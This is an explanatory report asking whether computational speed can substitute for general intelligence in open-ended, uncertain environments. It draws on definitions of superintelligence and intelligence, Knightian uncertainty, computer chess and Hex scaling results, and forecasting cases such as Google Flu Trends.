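# Can Speed Substitute for General Intelligence in Open-Ended, Uncertain Environments?

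## What do speed, general intelligence and open-ended uncertainty mean?

Computers outperform people at many tasks because they calculate faster, but researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how far that advantage extends. Some have long argued that speed gives computers the advantage only where the rules and the goal stay fixed, and that a changing, uncertain world requires general intelligence, which speed cannot replace. Others expect larger systems, wider search and repeated attempts to overcome this limit.

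People disagree about whether speed can substitute for general intelligence partly because they use the terms loosely. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) remarked in a Gresham College lecture that speed alone cannot be enough, because very fast arithmetical calculators have existed for decades and nobody mistakes them for superior minds. The AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" supports the other side. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting this lesson, which is that in the long run, methods that exploit more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. Neither point settles much, because a calculator is fast at only one thing and Sutton's lesson covers learning as well as raw calculation.

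### Three senses of speed

In this report, speed means how much computation a system completes per unit of real-world time. A system can use that computation in three ways. It can shorten latency, the delay between observing a situation and acting on it, which matters most in tasks such as braking a car. It can work through a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, in the time a person needs for a short chain. Or it can make many attempts at once and keep the best, if it can tell which is best. A verifier is a procedure that checks candidate answers, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

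These uses of speed compete with each other. A processor that executes a thousand steps a second can act after a millisecond, having taken one step, or after ten seconds, having taken ten thousand. A thousand such processors complete a million steps a second in total, but no single chain of reasoning grows by more than a thousand steps a second. One processor a thousand times faster could either extend a single chain by a million steps a second or work through the separate attempts in turn. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one would. The guide says a group may do better than this suggests when its members know different things.

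In AI research, search means generating and comparing many candidate moves, plans or answers before choosing one. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering or acting, rather than during training.

### Faster minds and better minds

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster, from a quality superintelligence. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, defines the latter as at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. Wilks's calculator is therefore not a counterexample to speed superintelligence, which speeds up a whole human mind rather than arithmetic alone. Bostrom also thought that the different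 forms could eventually lead to one another, so a fast mind might reach quality superintelligence indirectly, by working out how to build it.

Vernor Vinge (1993) drew a similar distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an earlier paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman" and took its powers seriously. If people who thought a million times more slowly than you locked you in a house, Vinge argued, then over some years of your own time you would come up with advice for them that incidentally set you free. (At that ratio, one week for them would be about 19,000 years for you.) "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than extra speed. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever add up to a human insight.

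Vinge clearly expected the answer to be no, though he added that a cleverly rewired dog might be different. Bostrom (1997), in a half-joking mailing-list post titled *Genius dogs*, proposed a scheme that requires only training. Twenty poodles learn the basic operations of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, with coloured lights as input and a push of the paw as output. Bostrom then imagines copying their brains into an enormously fast computer, where the virtual dogs run up and down a tape that carries their instructions. The majority's answer counts, so one inattentive dog cannot spoil the calculation. Since a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical computation, the dogs could together simulate the brain of a human genius.

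The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the genius is all in the program on the tape, which someone else had to write. The dogs only run it. Vinge's dog has no such program to run. People can write programs for themselves, which is one reason a fast human mind is much harder to judge than a fast dog.

### General intelligence

If general intelligence simply meant skill at many tasks, a developer could buy it, by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data for every task on the list. François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes that objection and proposes to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving aside a weight for how much each task matters, a task's contribution to the measure is the expected value of

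$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains when it starts. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning. Generalization difficulty measures, from zero to one, how far the behaviour needed later differs from the simplest behaviour that worked perfectly in training.

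Chollet illustrates that last quantity with points on a line. A program learns that the point at −0.75 has the label "false" and the point at 0.15 the label "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails on a new point at −0.1 whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Handling new cases can therefore require keeping information that seemed unnecessary for the earlier ones.

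Suppose two systems both master a task of difficulty 0.5, each starting with priors of 0.2, but one needs experience worth 0.3 and the other needs 0.8. With skill set at 1, the first scores 1 and the second 0.5. These scores don't depend on how long each system took, so the second may have finished within an hour and the first after a year. Chollet mentions efficiency in time and computation as possible additions to the definition, but leaves them out. On this account, speed cannot make a system more intelligent, but it can make the system perform better, and so might make up for a lack of intelligence. The related term sample efficiency refers to how little experience of the world a system needs to reach a given level of skill.

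Chollet treats generality, even in humans, as a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks. For example, people are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but much worse at finding the longest one.

Other definitions count speed as part of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits this into ten abilities, following a standard theory of human cognition, and gives each a tenth of the total score. Speed is one of the ten, and its tests include reading, copying text, simple arithmetic, reaction time and moving a pointer. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got 3 points out of 10 for speed, so the 30-point gain came entirely from the other abilities,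 although the speed scale is coarse and several of its tests depend on handling images and sound, where GPT-5 was slow.

An average of this kind lets one point of speed make up for one missing point of memory or reasoning, up to a maximum of ten. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that excellence in one ability can then hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this, and give the example of a system that scores 90% in total but cannot store any long-term memories. Chollet's definition is more useful here because it keeps speed and intelligence separate, so one can ask how far speed makes up for a lack of intelligence.

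### From a closed task to Knightian uncertainty

A delivery robot's first job might be in a warehouse where nothing else moves, the floor plan is complete and success means taking the shortest route to the right shelf. This is a closed task, meaning the rules, the possible actions and the measure of success are all settled in advance. A faster computer only finds the best route sooner.

Next the robot goes to an office building with an unreliable lift. According to past records, the lift fails one day in twenty and each failure causes a ten-minute delay. A ramp always adds two minutes. The lift's expected delay is half a minute, so the robot should take it. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used the word "risk" only for such cases, where calculation or past statistics give the distribution of outcomes. Grouping many such cases makes the total more predictable,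 so a firm that sends robots to a thousand such buildings can plan for about fifty broken lifts a day. Speed helps here too, because a fast machine can simulate far more complicated combinations of lifts, traffic and weather.

Knight used "uncertainty" only for situations too unusual to belong to any group of similar cases, and economists now call this Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the building has two entrances, and each morning a porter decides how likely each is to be open, on grounds the robot cannot discover. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) contains an abstract version of this problem. The chance of success is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first option and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second, and an unknown, possibly hostile mechanism picks new values before every step. An agent that prepares for the worst chooses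 the second option because its chance of success is at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. It keeps that choice even after a run of successes at the first option, because the mechanism may be luring it into switching. Analysing the record of past mornings faster would not help the robot, because past results carry no information about the next one. This depends on how strange the mechanism is, and the same paper has a less hostile setting in which the agent does learn.

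The robot's two entrances are known in advance. Events that nobody has anticipated, such as a new fashion among teenagers for riding on delivery robots, cause worse trouble. Lehman and colleagues quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King on why we cannot assign probabilities to such events: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." Lehman and colleagues count the ability to succeed, or at least to fail gracefully, in unforeseeable situations as a part of general intelligence that machine learning has neglected. Whether such uncertainty defeats calculation is a separate question.

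The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Knight had already granted part of this, writing that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to someone facing a single isolated decision. Friedman's argument works quite well for the porter, since the robot could assume some odds for each door. It works less well for the teenagers, because a planner who assigns a few per cent to "something else" can't use that number to work out what to do when it happens.

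*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) describes an agent that adds situations missing from its model as it becomes aware of them. The agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy, has a proven upper bound that is competitive with the bounds for methods that never face unknown unknowns. But the agent learns over repeated episodes, and a robot that meets a new situation on a busy road may not get a second try.

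### Open-endedness

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) observes that "open" in machine learning tends to mean a series of fixed environments that differ only moderately from each other. Economists use the word for a world in which new events occur with no statistical link to earlier ones. Here, an open-ended environment is one that keeps producing situations, and sometimes goals, that nobody specified in advance.

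Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal version. A system produces a sequence of things, which they call artifacts, and an observer tries to predict them. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$. The system is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at any time $t$, there is always a harder artifact still to come:

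$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the past always improves the prediction of a given later artifact:

$$\forall\, t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system satisfies both conditions. A television showing random noise does not, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated kinds of noise stays novel but isn't learnable, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. The porter's doors are unlearnable in much the same way. A city street is a better candidate for open-endedness, because it keeps surprising the delivery robot, but what the robot learned from last month's surprises still helps somewhat with this month's.

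Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs new but can learn nothing from them, an aerospace engineering student finds them both new and learnable, and a superintelligent alien may understand them perfectly and find nothing new. The answer also depends on the timescale. An agent called AdA, which trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, stopped producing much novelty after about a month.

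On this definition, a closed task can still contain open-endedness. The paper's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. During training it kept finding strategies that were new to experts and that experts could learn from, though the rules of the game never changed. In the paper's terms, AlphaGo is open-ended but narrow. The delivery robot has the harder job, because the novelty comes from the world it has to act in.

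### Speed and intelligence as a rate of exchange

Given these definitions, the dispute is about how much extra speed a system that needs more experience to learn would require to match one that needs less, in a given environment and at a given level of performance. In the warehouse, a finite amount is sufficient, because enough search finds the shortest route however poorly the robot learns. At the porter's doors, neither speed nor intelligence raises the guaranteed chance of success above 0.4, so a fast system's failure there is no evidence that a more intelligent one would have done better. The informative cases lie between these two, where a good learner makes progress and a fast system may or may not catch up.

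The rate at which speed can substitute for intelligence is hard to measure. Ten times the speed has a clear meaning, but *Superintelligence 5* notes that there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of a mind by ten. In practice, one has to count how many more attempts, or how much more thinking time, a weaker system needs to equal a stronger one. Knight, writing about people in business, judged accuracy and rapidity of judgment to be "more or less independent endowments", which gives no reason to expect one rate for all purposes. The extra attempts or time needed may stay modest in some environments and rise steeply in others. Sceptics go furthest, claiming that in an open-ended world there comes a point beyond which no amount of speed is enough.

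## Why does faster search win closed games?

Closed games are the easiest place to measure how far speed can substitute for intelligence, because the rules never change, a computer can play as many games as the budget allows, and the results clearly measure skill. The most famous successes of speed have also been in closed games, above all chess.

### How a program looks ahead

A chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's legal replies to each, and so on, building a branching set of positions called a game tree. It cannot follow most lines to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a leading chess program, scored positions in 2016. Stockfish checked each position for features that people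 had chosen, such as the pieces left on the board, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. Such a score means little halfway through an exchange of pieces, so Stockfish first played out any pending captures and checks.

The program then carries the scores back up the tree. Suppose White can play move A or move B. Black has two replies to A, which lead to positions worth +1 and +3 to White. Black will choose the one that is worse for White, so A is worth +1. If Black's first reply to B leads to a position worth −2, B can be worth no more than −2, and the program can drop it without looking at any other reply. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves time without changing the value of the chosen move.

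The search procedure works only because chess is a closed task, in which the program can list every legal move and compute the position it leads to.

### What a faster machine gains

Players of computer chess call one move by one side a ply. If each position offers $b$ legal moves, looking $d$ plies ahead means examining about $b^d$ positions, so a machine that can examine $N$ positions in the time available reaches a depth of

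$$d = \frac{\ln N}{\ln b}$$

A machine $s$ times faster examines $sN$ positions, which adds $\ln s / \ln b$ plies. In chess $b$ is roughly 35, so without pruning, doubling the speed adds only 0.2 of a ply. Pruning saves most when the program tries the best move first in every position. It then needs just one good reply to reject each bad move, so the tree branches fully only at every other ply, and the effective $b$ falls to the square root of 35, about 5.9. Each further ply then takes almost six times as much computation as the one before it, so doubling the speed adds 0.4 of a ply and a thousandfold speed-up adds 3.9.

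Real engines do better than this by also skipping moves that merely look bad. In its account of a 2017 match, ChessBase estimated that slowing Stockfish down 900 times would reduce its search depth by roughly eight moves. If "moves" here means plies, the effective $b$ is only about 2.3. But skipping unpromising moves safely requires some knowledge of which moves tend to fail, so this part of an engine's depth comes from knowledge of chess.

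### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue is the usual example of a machine that won by brute force. Its predecessor, Deep Thought, examined about 700,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). By February 1996 Deep Blue was examining 50 to 100 million a second, but it still lost 4–2 to the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts a human player's speed at two positions a second, so Kasparov won despite searching at least 25 million times more slowly. With ideal pruning, a speed advantage that large adds nine or ten plies to the search depth. Kasparov's judgement about which lines to examine, and about who stood better at the end of them, outweighed that extra depth.

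IBM returned in May 1997 with 480 purpose-built chess chips and won 3.5–2.5. Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match, or about 23 billion in three minutes. The formula gives a depth of about 13 plies for that many positions, and Campbell and colleagues report that a three-minute search covered every line to an average depth of 12.2. The machine followed forcing sequences, such as strings of checks, much further. Its designers chose this uneven search because strong players calculate some lines deeper than any uniform search could reach.

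Extra speed explains little of the change between Deep Blue's two matches against Kasparov. The machine became 1.3 to 2.5 times faster, which is worth half a ply at most. Campbell and colleagues had decided the search was already good enough, and they spent most of the intervening time on the scoring function. It grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, some of which addressed specific weaknesses Kasparov had exposed. IBM also made the scoring adjustable between games, according to the *BYTE* article *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* (1997). Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, calls speed "secondary" in the redesign, though still important.

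A six-game match decided by one point is too little evidence to tell which change made the difference. But speed clearly mattered a lot over the longer run. *BYTE* reported a 4,000-fold increase in speed since 1985, which is worth almost five plies. Without it, tuning alone could not have made the machine strong enough to challenge a world champion.

### A newer program on older machines

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. On the Elo scale, a player rated $D$ points above an opponent should on average score

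$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured how speed alone affected the playing strength of one program, Stockfish 8. Hippke treats it as the strongest engine of 2020, but a reader pointed out that it dates from 2016. Hippke started with the program's rating on a known computer, played it against a copy with half the thinking time, and kept halving the time until the program had less than a four-thousandth of the original. Each row of the table uses sixteen times the computation of the row above.

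| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Average gain per doubling | Expected score against a copy at half the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1,903 | – | – |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 225 | 78% |
| 1,092,300 | 3,205 | 101 | 64% |
| 17,476,400 | 3,302 | 24 | 53% |

The individual doublings are noisy (one added 67 points and the next 108), but the gains shrink overall. The depth formula explains only part of this trend. According to the formula, every doubling adds the same fraction of a ply, so the shrinking gains mean that each extra ply is also worth less than the last. One likely reason is that strong engines already avoid most losing moves and draw most of their games, which keeps their ratings close together. Some of the flattening therefore reflects how little room for improvement is left in chess, and there is little reason to expect the same curve in a task without that ceiling.

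Hippke also estimated the oldest computer on which Stockfish 8 could play at Kasparov's level. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke's earlier post, gave a desktop PC from 1994. The 2021 measurements moved the date to 1997, still about nine years before PCs reached that level with the programs of their day. Stockfish 8 reached a rating of about 2,850, close to Kasparov's in 1997, while examining roughly 100,000 positions per move, compared with Deep Blue's 23 billion. The ratio is very rough because ratings of people and programs come from different pools of players, but better programming had reduced the search needed by a factor of at least 100,000. Some of that reduction came from better scoring and some from better pruning, and Hippke's experiments do not separate them.

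### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, replaced the handmade scoring with a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Monte Carlo tree search then simulates many lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The program picks its move according to how often the simulations chose each one. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the choices of the search, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the search then produces better training examples for the next round.

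*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still outscored Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Stockfish took the lead only when it had thirty times as much thinking time as AlphaZero, according to Chess.com's report, *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*.

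These figures understate how much computation AlphaZero used. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) puts a single evaluation by an AlphaZero network at 1.77 billion arithmetic operations, so 60,000 evaluations a second take about 100 trillion operations a second. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, which Stockfish could not use, so the two programs' hardware is hard to compare. DeepMind also used 5,000 such chips for about nine hours just to generate the practice games for training, as much chip time as AlphaZero would use in several thousand match games. The result therefore shows that a program can do well with a narrow search if it uses enough computation to judge each position, but not that it needs less computation overall.

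Stockfish's developers adopted a small neural network that a program can update with little computation after every move, an idea from computer shogi (Japanese chess), and by 2020 Stockfish was again the strongest engine, according to *PAWN* (2026). *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish's April 2026 rating as 3,652, compared with 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. Leela has nevertheless won several recent tournaments that included Stockfish. The best engines now all combine fast search with learned judgement, in different proportions.

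### An exchange rate in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much judgement and search can substitute for each other in programs that play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex suits this purpose because the board can be any size and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, which sets an upper limit for measuring playing strength. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes using AlphaZero's method, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and played the snapshots against each other.

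In Hex, between random play and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. Perhaps a Hex program in effect samples strategies and uses the best, although Jones says the matching odds may be a coincidence.

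Jones then varied the amount of search at the moment of play, from 1 position to 512. On the nine-by-nine board, a network with ten times the training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. If $C$ stands for computation, equal strength therefore requires

$$C_{\text{play}} \propto C_{\text{training}}^{-1.2}$$

so moving from a 512-position search to none would take roughly 200 times the training. That is expensive for a single game and cheap for a program that will play millions, because the training happens once and the search happens on every move. Jones had thought of computation during play as much cheaper than computation during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, Jones suggests that the key difference is that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position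 that might arise.

In Hex, then, computation used for training and computation used for search can each replace the other at a steady and favourable rate. But both the trained network and the search tree were built for one game with fixed rules. Jones did not test the harder question of whether extra speed could make up for a poor ability to learn.

### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that plays chess without searching ahead. Stockfish first estimated the value of every legal move in each position from ten million human games, about 15 billion estimates in all. The network, which has 270 million parameters, learned to predict these values. To play, it scores each legal move once and picks the highest. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast online games. Almost every game soon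 leaves the positions in the training data, so the network cannot simply have memorised its moves.

The same network rated only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do, and that ratings from the two groups may not compare well. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) decline to call any such network a grandmaster because nobody has tested one in slow tournament games. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It gave several winning moves the same top score and could keep switching between plans, so its developers let Stockfish choose among the top moves in those positions.

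Adding search to a strong network still helps a great deal. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, 400 simulations per move raised Leela's rating from 2,418 to 2,858 and AlphaZero's from 1,992 to 2,470. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a larger gain for a newer program, from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the full one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches. That was about 240 points below the full network with 10,000, so ten times as many searches did not make up for the small network's poorer evaluation of positions.

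In a game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela was losing but set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still gave a score that normally means a certain win, and its score stayed high for over 100 moves. A network trained by Monroe and Chalmers, working without search, put the chance of a draw at 76% and gave the only drawing move a probability of 93%. It had learned to recognise the pattern, whereas an ordinary search 100 moves ahead for each side would have to examine about $10^{154}$ positions, even with ideal pruning. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to show off their network, and search has the advantage on tactical puzzles. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish solved 99.8% of the puzzles and their own network solved 95.4%.

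So far, most of the judgement in searchless chess comes from search that another program did earlier. Miłosz and colleagues point out that each of these networks learned by imitating a stronger and slower teacher, usually a program that searches. Stockfish's estimates for the 2024 network alone took the equivalent of about 8,900 days on a single processor. Miłosz and colleagues tried to take a network beyond its teacher by letting it play itself without any search. Its puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its playing strength barely changed.

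### The "Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) uses chess as a main example. Sutton bases the lesson on a recurring pattern in which researchers who build their own understanding into a program usually make quick progress and then get stuck, while search and learning can keep using more computation as it gets cheaper. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* reads the essay as claiming that extra computation matters by orders of magnitude and clever algorithms by a factor of two at most. Hippke's results contradict that claim, since better algorithms were worth two to three orders of magnitude compared with the PC programs of earlier years. But Sutton argues against building in human knowledge, so better general methods of search or learning don't contradict the lesson.

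On that reading, the history of chess mostly supports Sutton. Deep Blue is a mixed case, because its thousands of handmade features mattered alongside its speed. AlphaZero fits much better, because it learned its own features from self-play and beat an engine that people had refined for years. Human knowledge still has some value. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a network around the geometry of the chessboard, and it matched a plainer design with about 60% of the computation. However, more computation could have produced the same improvement.

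In chess, speed replaced knowledge, and learned judgement then replaced much of the speed, but acquiring that judgement also took computation. It also took a great deal of experience. Ruoss and colleagues report that AlphaZero trained on 44 million games. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero needed about 240 such lifetimes. By Chollet's measure, it was a very inefficient learner. That hardly matters in chess, because the rules provide a perfect simulator and playing another million games takes only electricity and time. A delivery robot cannot practise on its street this way unless somebody first specifies how the street behaves.

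## Why might genuine uncertainty defeat fast calculation?

A program can calculate only over possibilities that it represents, and the statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice for cases where it represents them all. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage restricted the theory to "small worlds", in which the decision-maker has a full list $S$ of the states the world might be in and knows the consequence $a(s)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The best action is the one with the largest value of

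$$\sum_{s \in S} p(s)\,u(a(s))$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability of the state and $u$ measures how good the consequence is. The economist Ken Binmore later used the term "large worlds" for everything outside these limits.

Savage gave two examples that the theory could not handle, playing chess and planning a picnic. The rules of chess determine every possible game, but there are about $10^{120}$ games, far too many to list. Speed helps with that problem, as the history of computer chess shows. But nobody can say in advance everything that might happen at a picnic. A faster computer can work through a longer list of mishaps, and might even write the list, but it cannot check whether the list is complete.

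### The case against speed

The argument that uncertainty defeats fast calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Calculation can identify the best action only if someone can list the possible states of the world and the consequences of each action.
2. An open-ended environment allows no complete list.
3. Without a complete list, a calculating system has to rely on patterns in past data, and more calculation with those patterns does not help when the world changes.
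4. People cope better in such environments, because general intelligence lets them manage without the list.

If all four are true, extra speed cannot replace general intelligence in an open-ended environment.

Much of the evidence about prediction comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his collaborators. Gigerenzer's "stable-world principle" holds that complex algorithms do best in stable, well-defined situations, while simple rules do better where the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, calls the same idea the "unstable-world principle". It cites a review of economic forecasts in which economists were better than simple rules at predicting government spending, which is very stable, and worse at predicting interest rates, which are volatile. Economists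 and simple rules did about equally well at predicting economic growth, which is in between in stability.

### Why a simple rule can predict better

Suppose the true value of some quantity is $f$, random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs each observation $y$, and a model makes the prediction $\hat f$ after learning from a sample of past cases. Averaged over the samples it might have received, its squared error is

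$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f]-f\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[\hat f])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a model's predictions over many samples. Variance measures how much the predictions differ from one sample to another. Adding adjustable parameters usually reduces bias, because the model can fit more patterns, and increases variance, because it also fits random noise in the sample.

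The delivery robot might use a model with ten adjustable weights to predict how long it will wait for the office lift. If the model has the right form, it has no bias, and its variance is on average $10\sigma^2/n$ after fitting the weights to $n$ past waits. A cruder rule always predicts two minutes, so it has no variance, but suppose it is typically wrong by half a minute. Its squared bias is then 0.25. If the noise $\sigma$ is one minute, the model's variance is 0.5 after 20 waits, so the crude rule predicts better. After 1,000 waits the variance is 0.01, and the model predicts much better. A faster computer would fit the weights sooner, but it would not change these errors.

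Simple rules also benefit when the world changes. Suppose the typical wait drifts up or down by about a minute from one day to the next, on top of the noise. Predicting that today's wait will equal yesterday's gives an average squared error of 3. Predicting the average of the last 100 days gives about 35, because most of those days are out of date. If the typical wait never drifts, the error is 2 using yesterday's wait and 1.01 using the 100-day average.

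Speed helps somewhat here, because a fast computer could test averages of every length on past data. In the drifting case, it would find that the average of the last two days does slightly better than either, with an error of 2.75. This result stays useful as long as the waits keep drifting at the same rate. Past data no longer helps in this way when the lift company installs a new control system and the waits start to change in a different pattern.

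### Google Flu Trends

Gigerenzer's favourite example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu. Google's engineers searched through 50 million Google queries, chose 45 variables and combined them into one prediction. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2007, and its predictions on data from 2007 and 2008 had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. As Katsikopoulos and colleagues point out, correlation is a poor measure of accuracy, since predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

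Google Flu Trends missed the swine flu outbreak in the summer of 2009 because its model had learned from winter outbreaks. Google increased the number of variables to about 160, but the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. Google updated the model twice more and closed the service in 2015.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that copies the latest official figure, which is normally a week old. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. The authorities later revise their weekly figures, so the rule had an unfair advantage if it used revised ones. With the figures as first published, the average error was 0.27 percentage points for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

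The comparison is weaker evidence for simplicity than it looks, because recent information seems to have mattered more than having few parameters. The rule used last week's official count, while the Google model used searches, and people also search for flu after reading about it in the news. A regression with two adjustable weights, using the same official count, did about as well as the rule on the revised figures and slightly better on the first-published ones, with an error of 0.24. Copying the figure from a year earlier is just as simple as copying last week's, but its error was 0.73, almost twice Google's.

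A study of customers gives cleaner evidence, because the complex model had all the information the simple rule used. Managers at an airline and a clothing company assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months would not return. According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, this rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing company's. A standard statistical model, fitted to the earlier half of the data, misclassified 27% and 25%. The two methods tied at an online music shop. Katsikopoulos and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 97 comparisons, in which complex forecasting methods had 27% more error on average than simple ones. That review predates today's large language models, so it is weak evidence about them.

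### Surprises that the problem leaves out

Lehman and colleagues locate the trouble earlier, in the way researchers define a learning problem before any data arrive. They concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The standard formulation gives the agent an environment with fixed rules and asks for the behaviour that maximises the expected value of

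$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \qquad (0 \le \gamma < 1)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

This formulation assumes that the world after training will be the same as the world during it. It also divides experience into separate episodes, so a robot that wears out its motors to finish one delivery faster is not penalized for the damage on the next. Discounting gives distant disasters almost no weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 1/23,000 of an immediate one, and a robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. Making the robot decide faster shortens its horizon in real time unless its designers also move $\gamma$ closer to 1, which tends to slow learning.

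Researchers have relaxed all these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues object that the relaxed versions still require a person to anticipate how the world might vary. For instance, an agent that trains on thousands of different tasks often only needs to work out which familiar kind of task it faces and apply a solution it already has, even though it may seem to be learning how to learn.

Optimisation can make an agent more fragile. An aircraft that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly cheaper to fly in normal conditions, so a program optimised only for those conditions may leave out the reserve fuel. A faster program would find that plan sooner.

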